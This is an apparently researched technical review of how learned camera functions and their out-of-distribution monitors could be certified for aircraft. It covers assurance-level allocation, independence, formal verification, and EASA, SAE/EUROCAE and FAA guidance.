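The pilot can also act as the recovery function. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, a monitor protects a learned autopilot, and the pilot can disconnect it or take the controls as a second backup. But the pilot needs time to understand what has happened. The runway finder's ODD extends from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. At 140 knots, the aircraft is 77 seconds from the runway at the far end of that range and about two seconds away at the near end.

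The German Aerospace Center's low-altitude cargo drone project uses a monitor that terminates the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it doesn't fly over populated areas. Ending the flight is acceptable for an unmanned aircraft over empty land, but not for an aircraft carrying passengers.

Recovery manoeuvres also carry risk, so false alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Suppose one recovery in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, and a monitor raises a false alarm on one landing in 100. False alarms alone would then cause a dangerous event once in a million landings. If such an event counted as a hazardous failure, the limit would be one in ten million, so the monitor could raise a false alarm on at most one landing in 1,000.

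Designers can reduce the problem by checking as much as possible before the aircraft depends on the network. An ODD check can reject an approach while the aircraft is still several miles out, when a go-around is easy and there may be fuel to divert, but it can't predict an error that begins in the last two seconds. If the camera is the only means of landing and the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to divert, there is no recovery function, and F3269 would not allow the crew to depend on the camera.

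## When the monitor is itself a learned model

Run-time assurance lets designers use a network that has not been assured to aviation standards, provided they can trust the monitor. Like the network, most out-of-distribution detectors depend on training data. Some contain a neural network, and others read the internal values of the network they monitor. Showing that the detector is trustworthy therefore raises many of the same difficulties as assuring the network.

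### Assurance levels for a function and its monitor

Aviation engineers grade development assurance by the worst effect an error could have. Level A is for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. They assign a level to each function, then to each item of software or hardware that performs it.

The rules for assigning levels come from guidelines whose current edition is SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a vendor's guide, this edition keeps the general principles but moves the detailed steps to a companion document, ARP4761A. Beland's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008) presented the rules for the drafting committee while the committee was preparing the previous edition. The table gives the levels from that draft.

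| Failure condition | One part, or parts that are not independent | Two independent parts, unequal levels | Two independent parts, equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, and at least C | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B, and at least D | C and C |
| Major | C | C, and the level that the other part's own errors require | D and D |

The two-part columns apply when both parts must go wrong to cause the failure condition. They apply to a network and its monitor because a wrong answer is dangerous only if the network gives it and the monitor lets it through. Neither part may have a lower level than its own errors would require.

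Cima and colleagues analyze a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft. If the system fails and alerts the crew, the effect is minor. If it fails silently while another aircraft is on a collision course, the effect is hazardous. Designers could therefore develop the monitor to Level B and the network to Level D, or both to Level C. On an aircraft that flies itself, the silent failure is catastrophic, and even an announced failure is hazardous if there is a threat. The network would then need at least Level C even with a Level A monitor, and it might need Level B because a network failure that the monitor detects and announces can still be hazardous.

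Designers also can't apply the table repeatedly. They may split a Level A function into two Level B parts, but may not then split each of those into two Level C parts, so no number of Level C detectors is enough for Level A. They must integrate the parts at the assurance level required for the whole failure condition.

### What counts as independent

Beland describes two kinds of independence that can justify lower levels. Functional independence means the parts have different functions and requirements, so a mistake in one requirement does not affect both. Design independence means the parts have different designs, so they don't share a software bug or an error from the same design tool. Physical separation doesn't lower the levels, because it doesn't protect against design errors. The edition published two years later, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010), has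 sections on both kinds of independence.

If two functions share an item, that item needs the level of the whole failure condition. This is a serious problem for a detector that scores the network's feature vector, because the layers that calculate the features serve both functions. In the traffic-warning example, those layers would need Level B, which designers hoped to avoid for the network by adding a monitor.

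Shared training data can also undermine functional independence. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, cites earlier research finding that a learned component's requirements are hidden in its data. If so, a network and a detector trained on the same images share some requirements, and an error in the images affects both.

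Engineers have to check independence rather than assume it. They do this through a common cause analysis, which can add safety requirements to the design, according to *ARP4761A Introduction*, a guide from the training company AFuzion.

### Failures that a network and its detector share

A detector that uses only the network's features cannot distinguish two images with the same features. Suppose a taxiway in low sun produces the same feature vector as a real runway. The network reports a runway for both images, and any score calculated from that vector is the same, so the detector can reject the taxiway only if it also rejects the runway.

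A detector has to recognise scenes that were missing from the network's training images, so sharing those images with it is not always harmful. Errors in the images are more dangerous than gaps. If some of them show taxiways labelled as runways, the network learns the mistake and the detector learns to treat such scenes as normal.

The runway-finder tests by Dario and colleagues provide some measured evidence, because their model-scope monitor reads the network's internal values. The table gives that monitor's rejection rates for clean images and for medium-strength corruption, calculated from their results.

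| Test images | Share of wrong answers rejected | Share of right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 8% |
| Brightness | 28% | 16% |
| Fog | 22% | 12% |
| Defocus blur | 22% | 20% |
| Frosted blur | 16% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise | 6% | 37% |

The monitor could barely distinguish the network's right answers from its wrong ones under either kind of blur, and it did worse than random rejection under noise. Some of the missed errors were probably on images where the network drew no box for the monitor to check, but these still count as failures of both the network and the monitor.

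The OOD monitor that does not use the network avoided this failure only by rejecting every noisy image. These results come from one network and a deliberately simple monitor, and other designs may share fewer failures.

Training several detectors separately may not solve the problem. Cima and colleagues think different models are likely to behave differently on out-of-distribution data, which would make disagreement between them a useful warning. But when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five Glow models with the same design and training images, the average still gave higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar house numbers than to images like those used in training.

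### Where a trained network does not fit DO-178C

Even a fully independent detector needs evidence that it meets its own assurance level. Developers usually produce that evidence by following DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, but a trained network fits two of the standard's objectives badly.

**Requirements traceability** means that developers can link each part of the code to a requirement. For example, the A330's ADIRU set airspeed to zero below 30 knots, and its developers could link that code to a requirement that included the 30-knot figure. But nobody writes a requirement for an individual parameter in a network. Cofer concluded in 2020 that nothing in the source code of a learned component can be traced to design intent.

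**Structural coverage** measures how much of the code runs during tests based on the requirements. Code that never runs may do something nobody intended. In a conventional program, a rule for icing might run only if a test simulates ice, so low coverage reveals the missing test. A neural network performs nearly the same calculations on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage, so the measurement doesn't show whether anyone tested the network in fog.

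Level D is a much easier place to start than Levels A to C. A table from Torens and colleagues lists objectives for detailed, low-level requirements, and for tracing code to them, at Levels A to C but not at Level D. A Level D component still needs high-level requirements, but developers can write these for a network, for example by specifying a maximum error.

### The regress argument

Schweiger and colleagues argue that a monitor based on AI shifts the certification problem to an additional component instead of solving it. In premises, the argument is:

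1. A monitor earns safety credit only if its developers have assured it to the level of the hazard it guards against.
2. Nobody can now assure a learned detector to that level.
3. Therefore, a learned detector earns no safety credit.

A second learned detector could watch the first, but it would need assurance too, and so on without end.

The first premise is well supported. In a comment reproduced in EASA's *Appendix 1 to ED Decision 2017/015/R* (2017), Airbus agreed that development should match the severity of the failure conditions to which it contributes. Torens and colleagues also say that a monitor needs the highest level required of the function it protects.

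A Level C detector could earn safety credit as one of a pair. Under the allocation rules, two independent Level C parts can cover a hazardous condition, although neither meets Level B alone. The detector cannot earn this credit if it shares features with the network it guards, because the two are then not independent. For a catastrophic condition, a Level C detector is acceptable only alongside a Level A part, so the network would have to be Level A.

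Another objection to the first premise uses Beland's rule that a system protecting against an external threat, such as windshear or fire, can have a lower level if the threat is rare. A designer might treat an unfamiliar scene as a rare threat and give the detector a lower level. However, the rule excludes operations that the crew plans, such as automatic landings. Engineers would also need to know how often dangerous scenes occur, and for a new camera function they usually don't.

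The second premise is true at the highest levels for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only applications without learned items at Level A or B. But it is too broad, because it treats all detectors and hazards alike. Level D is enough for a minor hazard, and some detectors are simple enough to verify thoroughly. Beland notes that a non-complex item may count as Level A if engineers have fully tested or analysed it.

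The Mahalanobis distance, for example, takes only a few lines of code to compute. Engineers can trace and test that code as usual, and check that it uses the right averages and covariances. It is harder to show that the score separates dangerous images from safe ones. If the features come from a large network, engineers have to assure that network too.

The argument therefore applies to detectors that depend on large networks and guard against hazardous or catastrophic errors. A learned detector can still be useful when safety doesn't depend on it. In Cofer's taxiing system, an untrusted autoencoder helped decide when normal operation could resume, while conventional monitors kept the aircraft safe.

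### What formal verification can prove about a small detector

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has some property for every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that engineers try. Schweiger and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that formal verification is feasible for a learned component only if the component has limited complexity and a restricted range of inputs and outputs, and engineers can write the conditions mathematically.

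Suppose a tiny detector uses only two properties of an image, its edges e and its brightness b, both between 0 and 1. Training has produced this score:

s = 3 × max(0, 1 − 20e) − max(0, b − 0.5)

The detector rejects the image if the score s is above 1.5. If e is at most 0.01, the edges term is at least 2.4 and the brightness term subtracts at most 0.5, so s is at least 1.9 and the detector rejects the image whatever its brightness. If e is at least 0.05, the edges term is zero and the detector never rejects the image.

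In the German Aerospace Center's drone flights, images taken through tape had an edges value of at most 0.01, and the others had at least 0.1. The proof would guarantee that this detector separated the two groups at every possible brightness, a guarantee that no number of test images could give.

Proving that the monitor rejects every image whose edge measure e is at most 0.01 would not prove that every dangerously blurred image has so few edges. Engineers can write the rejection rule as a formula, but they have no formula for the images in which the network will misplace the runway. They would still need test data to connect the two.

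Proofs also become harder as the input grows. A detector that takes a 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 inputs instead of two. For networks like this, a common aim is to prove local robustness, for example that slightly changing each pixel of a particular test image would not change the decision. Schweiger and colleagues report a call for more work on global properties, which would cover all inputs. They consider formal verification almost ready for smaller applications, such as control laws.

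### Learned components at low assurance levels

Developers have begun to seek approval for learned components under existing processes, starting with functions where errors matter least. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins chose this function because it was Level D and the pilot always decided whether to follow the advice.

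Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, information about the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on how to show compliance, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper, a document it uses for novel certification questions. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements on the grounds that the network was only part of a larger system.

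This is a precedent for the kind of evidence a regulator may accept, but it is weak evidence that a learned detector could guard a hazardous function, because a pilot can ignore a bad altitude recommendation.

A runway-sign classifier that Dmitriev and others presented in 2023 aimed for a higher assurance level. According to Torens and colleagues, it has a Level C monitor that supervises two dissimilar Level D components. This resembles the unequal-level option for a major failure condition in Beland's table. If the monitor is conventional software that compares two learned classifiers, no learned part needs more than Level D. But the monitor would miss a sign that both classifiers misread in the same way, so the designers would need evidence that the two fail differently.

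### Assuring the network, filter and detector together

Cima and colleagues instead treat the network, the tracking filter that combines its outputs over time, and the OOD detector as one function, which needs a high assurance level as a whole. They argue that designers can't lower that level by putting the function behind a run-time monitor.

Their reasoning starts with what developers can guarantee about a network. Statistical theory can give a bound of this form:

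average error on new inputs < average error measured in development + ε

The margin ε shrinks as the amount of data grows. The bound applies only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the development data, so a detector must reject other inputs. The tracking filter also usually assumes that the network's errors average zero and are not correlated from one image to the next. Both assumptions can fail if the network makes similar errors on several images in a row, as it can in a scene with little training data.

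Cima and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse the detector statistically, much as they analyse the network. They also keep the learned part small. Their network processes single images, and conventional software handles everything that depends on time.

They doubt that a separate monitor can do the work instead. To notice that another aircraft has entered the runway, a monitor has to recognise the aircraft, which is the difficult part of the original task. If the monitor must be that complex, they say, designers could probably build a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the function itself. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the function's failures, without making the function work more often.

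This argument is convincing when checking an answer is as hard as finding it, but sometimes checking is much easier. For example, a monitor can use satellite navigation to detect that a taxiing aircraft is leaving the centreline, without analysing an image. Cima and colleagues accept that run-time assurance can be valid where such a monitor is possible, but they don't settle how designers might earn credit for it. Their own approach also has a drawback, because a function that needs Level B as a whole has to wait if regulators accept learned items only up to Level C.

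### Keeping the trusted monitor conventional

Advocates of run-time assurance avoid the regress by using a monitor that has no learned components. Schweiger and colleagues see no reason why any kind of AI could not fly inside such a "safety container", provided developers can build the monitor and the backup with methods that regulators already accept and keep both strictly separate from the AI. ASTM (2021) lists a similar benefit, the ability to use functions that lack the usual DO-178 evidence.

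*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study for NASA and the FAA, applies run time assurance to a concept for an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, including its automatic landing function, and compares it with a conventional development process.

This approach is in some tension with the allocation rules. In Beland's table, even a Level A monitor doesn't allow the function it monitors to fall below Level C when the failure condition is catastrophic, so a function with no assurance would not qualify. Cima and colleagues also note that EASA had not recognised the 2017 edition of ASTM's standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

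Torens and colleagues focus on making the trusted monitor easier to certify. They write its rules in RTLola, a formal language for checking streams of data. A compiler checks that the rules have one unambiguous result, calculates how much memory they need, and then turns them into program code.

One example is a monitor for ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their own positions. The monitor compares each broadcast with an independent measurement from the receiving aircraft's surveillance sensor. The two must agree within 0.25 nautical miles in range, 45° in bearing and 200 feet in altitude, and the monitor must repeat this check every ten seconds. If the check fails, the system can limit which warnings or manoeuvres it allows instead of shutting down.

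The compiler copies each requirement's identification number into the code that implements it, which provides the traceability that a trained network lacks. The method works only for rules that engineers can write down, so it suits checks on position, speed and image brightness better than an instruction to reject unfamiliar scenes.

A precise rule can also be wrong. One requirement in the example limits the bearing error to 0.8° when the other aircraft is more than 14 nautical miles away, but the RTLola rule as printed raises the alarm when the error is 0.8° or less. The printed program code for calculating that error also omits the brackets in the RTLola formula, so it gives a different result. These may be slips in preparing the paper. In a real monitor, engineers would have to catch the reversed rule by reviewing or testing it against the original requirement, because a compiler can't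 detect that a rule differs from what they intended. To catch the wrong calculation, they would have to check the generated code or qualify the compiler, which means showing that its output is reliable.

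## Regulators' and standards bodies' guidance on input monitoring

An aircraft maker gets credit for a monitor only if the regulator accepts the evidence for it. EASA described the evidence it expects for learned functions in Issue 2 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives, not a regulation, but may apply it to a particular aircraft through a certification review item, a document for questions specific to one project.

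The objectives set out what the applicant, the company seeking approval, should do. Many come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept. The objectives often apply to a constituent, which is the learned model together with the software and hardware grouped with it.

### Operating conditions at two levels

EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which covers the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the AI/ML constituent. Under objective CO-04, the applicant defines the operational domain while describing how people will use the system. Under DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and links them to the operational domain where possible.

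The ODD usually needs extra parameters, such as the camera's brightness and contrast or the blur that vibration causes. Its ranges are occasionally wider than those of the operational domain, because training beyond the limits can improve performance near them. For example, the runway finder's developers might train on descent paths of 2 to 4° for a system that may operate only between 2.2 and 3.8°. A monitor that used only the training range would accept a descent path of 3.9°, so the system would need a separate check on its operating limits.

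EASA expects the parameters to come from industry standards, and experts to review whether the list is correct and complete. It also asks applicants to plan for three kinds of awkward data:

- An **outlier** is outside the range of at least one parameter.
- A **novelty**, such as the wet-runway glare in the earlier example, passes only because the list of parameters is incomplete.
- An **inlier** is a wrong value that falls inside the ODD because of an error in handling the data, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit recorded as Celsius.

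A range check catches only the outliers. An inlier looks as ordinary as the readings from the frozen vanes on the A320 near Perpignan.

### The monitoring objectives

The table summarises the objectives in Issue 2 that bear most directly on monitoring.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write requirements for monitoring the ODD and performance, detecting OOD inputs and recording data |
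| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in the constituent's output |
| EXP-05 | Make the system monitor whether its inputs are inside the ODD |
| EXP-06 | Make the system monitor whether its outputs are within performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Make the system monitor whether confidence is at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of the three kinds of monitoring |
| SA-03 | Set targets, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking design assumptions in service |
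| SRM-01 and SRM-02 | Decide whether the remaining risk needs another layer of protection, and provide it |

Under EASA's EXP-05, inputs should be "within the specified ODD boundaries (both in terms of input parameter range and distribution)". The German Aerospace Center's drone monitor shows how a system can check ranges in flight. Checking distribution is harder because a single input doesn't have a distribution.

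Suppose the ODD states that one landing in ten is at dusk. An airline changes its schedule, and eight of its next 20 landings are at dusk. Each landing is within the ODD's ranges, but if one landing in ten were still at dusk, a set of 20 would include eight or more dusk landings only about once in 2,400 sets. To address such changes, EASA asks organisations to keep assessing safety in service and to look for drift in recorded data.

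SA-03 introduces numerical values, but the applicant chooses them. If the safety assessment assumes one dangerous input per 100 flight hours, engineers would expect ten in an evaluation period of 1,000 hours. They might investigate if they count 20 or more, which would happen in about one in 290 periods if the assumed rate were correct. The count would still omit any dangerous inputs that neither the monitor nor the crew noticed.

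EXP-06 and EXP-07 concern the output. The geometric check on runway corners is one way to test an output in flight. Confidence monitoring depends on how reliable the confidence figure is, and classifiers can be highly confident about random noise.

### Inputs outside the operating conditions

EASA's guidance on safety assessment covers what should happen when an input falls outside the ODD. It expects applicants to use one or more of three measures:

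1. Monitor whether the input is outside the ODD or the operational domain.
2. Add functions that let the constituent keep delivering the intended behaviour outside the ODD.
3. Add functions that keep the system safe outside the operational domain.

The German Aerospace Center's drone illustrates the difference between the second and third. At 70 m, it would be above its network's height limit but inside its operational domain, so the constituent would need another way to find people, perhaps a different sensor. At 120 m, it would be outside its operational domain, where EASA says the system cannot fulfil its intended function. EASA expects monitoring, alerts and procedures to keep the operation safe there.

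EASA considers monitoring relatively simple when there are few inputs, as with data from simple sensors. For images, it says applicants could consider an OOD detector, but it doesn't name an algorithm or a test set.

Under objective HF-31, the system should also be able to diagnose a failure and give the user the pertinent information, including what went wrong and why. Under HF-32, it should be able to propose a solution. An OOD score that is the same for fog and a defocused lens would not meet these objectives by itself.

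### Protection against the remaining risk

EASA accepts that developers may not be able to explain a network fully or meet every development objective. Under SRM-01, the applicant considers how far it has met those objectives, any service experience, how autonomous the system is and how critical the function is. If the remaining risk is too high, SRM-02 calls for an extra layer of protection.

In one EASA example, a monitor can check the constituent's output and switch to a conventional backup. In the other, the user can switch off a function whose errors are distracting. Neither depends on recognising unfamiliar inputs, although an input monitor could add an earlier warning.

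The extra protection EASA allows resembles run-time assurance but gives the monitor a more limited role. It can compensate only for partly met objectives on explainability and learning assurance (EASA's term for the process that controls errors in training), not for gaps in the safety assessment. The applicant has to include the protective function in that assessment and may have to show that the function is independent of the constituent.

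### The assurance level of a detector

For now, EASA excludes Level A and B items from learned constituents. It also asks applicants not to reduce the assurance level of any item inside a constituent. It may revisit both limits after gaining experience.

In the traffic-warning example, the usual allocation rules allow a Level B monitor with a Level D network, or Level C for both. EASA's limits appear to rule out both options if the monitor and network are inside one constituent. Without a reduction in level, the hazardous silent failure would require Level B for both parts, which EASA does not yet accept there.

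Designers could put a conventional Level B monitor outside the constituent. EASA also lets the safety analysis assign different levels to different constituents, so a separate Level C detector might be able to protect a Level C network if the two are independent.

However, DA-02 lists OOD detection among the constituent's own requirements. A detector inside the constituent has the same maximum assurance level as the network, currently Level C. This resembles the joint assurance proposed in Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II*. It doesn't help a designer who wants to use a highly assured detector to compensate for a less assured network.

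### From test results to a failure probability

When a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA wants performance measurements to give a conservative estimate of how often the constituent will fail. It suggests an approach that works roughly as follows:

1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it.
2. List the ways the constituent can fail.
3. Choose performance measures and the thresholds needed to meet the safety limits.
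4. Convert the measured performance into a probability for each kind of failure.
5. Estimate how much worse the model could perform on new data, and add a margin.
6. Recalculate the probabilities with that margin.
7. Calculate how later processing, such as a tracking filter, changes them.
8. Find parts of the ODD where errors are concentrated, and add limits or change the design.

Engineers could use these steps to derive a requirement for a monitor. Suppose the safety assessment classifies an undetected wrong runway position as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per landing. In tests, the network gives a lasting wrong position on one landing in 1,000, and the engineers assume a rate of three in 1,000 to leave a margin. The monitor may then miss at most one in 300 of those errors.

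To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 900 wrong landings without a miss. If one landing in 1,000 is wrong, they would have to record about 900,000 landings, unless they could produce realistic errors on purpose.

The eight steps don't show how often inputs from outside the development conditions will occur, or how many of them the detector will miss. EASA warns that the error estimates are averages, and acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

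### Proposed rules and Issue 3

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for comment on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026).

EASA presents the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers the aviation areas named in the act and is meant to provide a framework for others later. The main change from Issue 2 is legal status, because the specifications would be part of EASA's regulatory material.

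AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking task say that it intends to amend certification specifications, among other texts, so the work could eventually affect the rules for large aeroplanes. The September 2026 paper mentions neither a second notice nor an opinion, the document in which EASA sends proposed rules to the European Commission. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work running until 2027.

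In the same September paper, EASA suggests questions that authorities can ask applicants, including how they detect and manage "performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour" after deployment, and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper gives no acceptable rate for any of these.

EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and opened it for comment for ten weeks. According to EASA, it adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3 AI, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

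These AI levels describe how much authority the system has and are separate from assurance levels A to E. At Level 1, the system only helps a person decide. At Level 2, it can make decisions and act, but a person can intervene at any time. At Level 3A, as EASA defined it in Issue 2, the person's authority is limited and depends on an alert.

Missed problems and false alarms therefore both matter more at Level 3A. If the monitor misses a problem, the supervisor may not know that anyone needs to intervene. False alarms can overwhelm the supervisor. If each drone produced one every ten flight hours, someone supervising 20 drones would get two an hour.

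### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

EASA expects industry standards to fill in some of the missing detail. SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Their process standard for learned components is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA technical meeting, describes the seventh draft of the standard of that name. The standard covers aircraft with and without crews, and air traffic systems on the ground. Its first issue applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service, which would include the runway finder. Developers can use it only if the safety assessment calls for Level C or lower.

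The draft adds a process for learned components to the existing standards for systems, software and hardware. System-level requirements guide the model's performance, data quality and development. As in EASA's guidance, developers can treat one or more models and their data processing as a single constituent.

The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It treats the sensors and processors as hardware that can fail at random. It also describes machine learning safety as meeting set performance thresholds with an accepted amount of error. A model could therefore qualify and still give some wrong answers, which the rest of the system would have to tolerate or catch.

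The presentation focuses on developing the learned component correctly. It gives no rule for how closely a system must monitor its operating domain, and no performance figure for an OOD detector. Later supporting material on use cases may show how developers apply the process to a complete system with a monitor.

The standard has taken longer than planned. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and 30 June 2027 for the report on use cases and the supporting information. A later issue of the standard is due to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, which EASA has already included in its proposed Issue 3.

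### The FAA's approach

The FAA's general rules on system safety and flight crew alerting apply whether or not a function is learned. A camera monitor on a large aeroplane would therefore have to meet the same probability limits and alerting requirements as a sensor monitor.

Those rules don't explain how to show that an OOD detector meets the limits. The FAA could agree on a detector's error rates for a particular aircraft through the issue paper process, which it used for the Collins Aerospace altitude network.

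### A required monitor without a required performance

EASA's monitoring objectives and the standards committee's presentation can be compared with what engineers already do for conventional monitors.

| Property | Conventional monitors | Monitors for learned functions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | Engineers derive a limit from the severity of the failure | EASA wants a conservative failure probability for the constituent, but sets no miss rate for its monitor |
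| False alarms | Engineers derive a limit from the effect of losing the function | No rate in the monitoring objectives |
| Coverage | Engineers list the faults, estimate their frequency and test the monitor | Applicants need data that cover the ODD, but EASA gives no required share of dangerous inputs to catch |
| Assurance level | Depends on the severity of the failure and the system's architecture | Up to Level C for items inside a learned constituent |
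| Detection time | Engineers fit it within the time the aircraft can tolerate the fault | No time in the monitoring objectives |

There is no universal miss rate for OOD detectors, just as the FAA doesn't set a single rate for all airspeed monitors. A suitable rate for an airspeed monitor depends on how often the sensor fails and what happens if the monitor misses the fault. A single rate for all OOD detectors would make little sense for the same reason.

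However, conventional monitors have established methods for deriving the figures. ARP6539 explains how to analyse a monitor's performance, and DO-229 sets binding limits for satellite receivers. An equivalent standard for OOD detectors would have to specify which unfamiliar inputs to test and in what proportions, how quickly the detector must respond, and how to count successive images of the same scene.

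Without such a method, a system can have the required monitoring and still perform badly. The three monitors on the runway finder checked some of the inputs and outputs, as EASA asks, but accepted about half of the wrong images and rejected many right ones. The monitoring objectives set no rejection rate that these monitors would fail to meet. An applicant would have to show separately that the landing function was accurate and available often enough.

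Researchers who work with EASA's guidance also want more detailed methods. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, says that the guidance gives limited help in turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about a learned constituent. For example, it is difficult to trace the operational domain through the ODD to the networks.

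Another problem is the demand for complete ODD coverage, which Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe as proof that no critical gaps remain inside the operating limits. They say existing methods struggle to provide this proof when there are many parameters. The runway finder has the same difficulty as the helicopter weight estimator. If each of its six landing parameters is divided into ten bands, its training images could cover at most 0.64% of the combinations. Engineers would have to argue that the network behaves predictably between the training examples.

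A detector's miss rate depends on how the detector handles dangerous inputs, including those outside the ODD. Coverage in this sense concerns only whether the development data fill the ODD, so even complete coverage would not give the miss rate.

In comments on the proposed rules, reported in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association ECA says it wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny, especially after a failure. It considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A detector that computes its score from a large network's features could face the same objection as the network it monitors, even if its measured miss rate is low.
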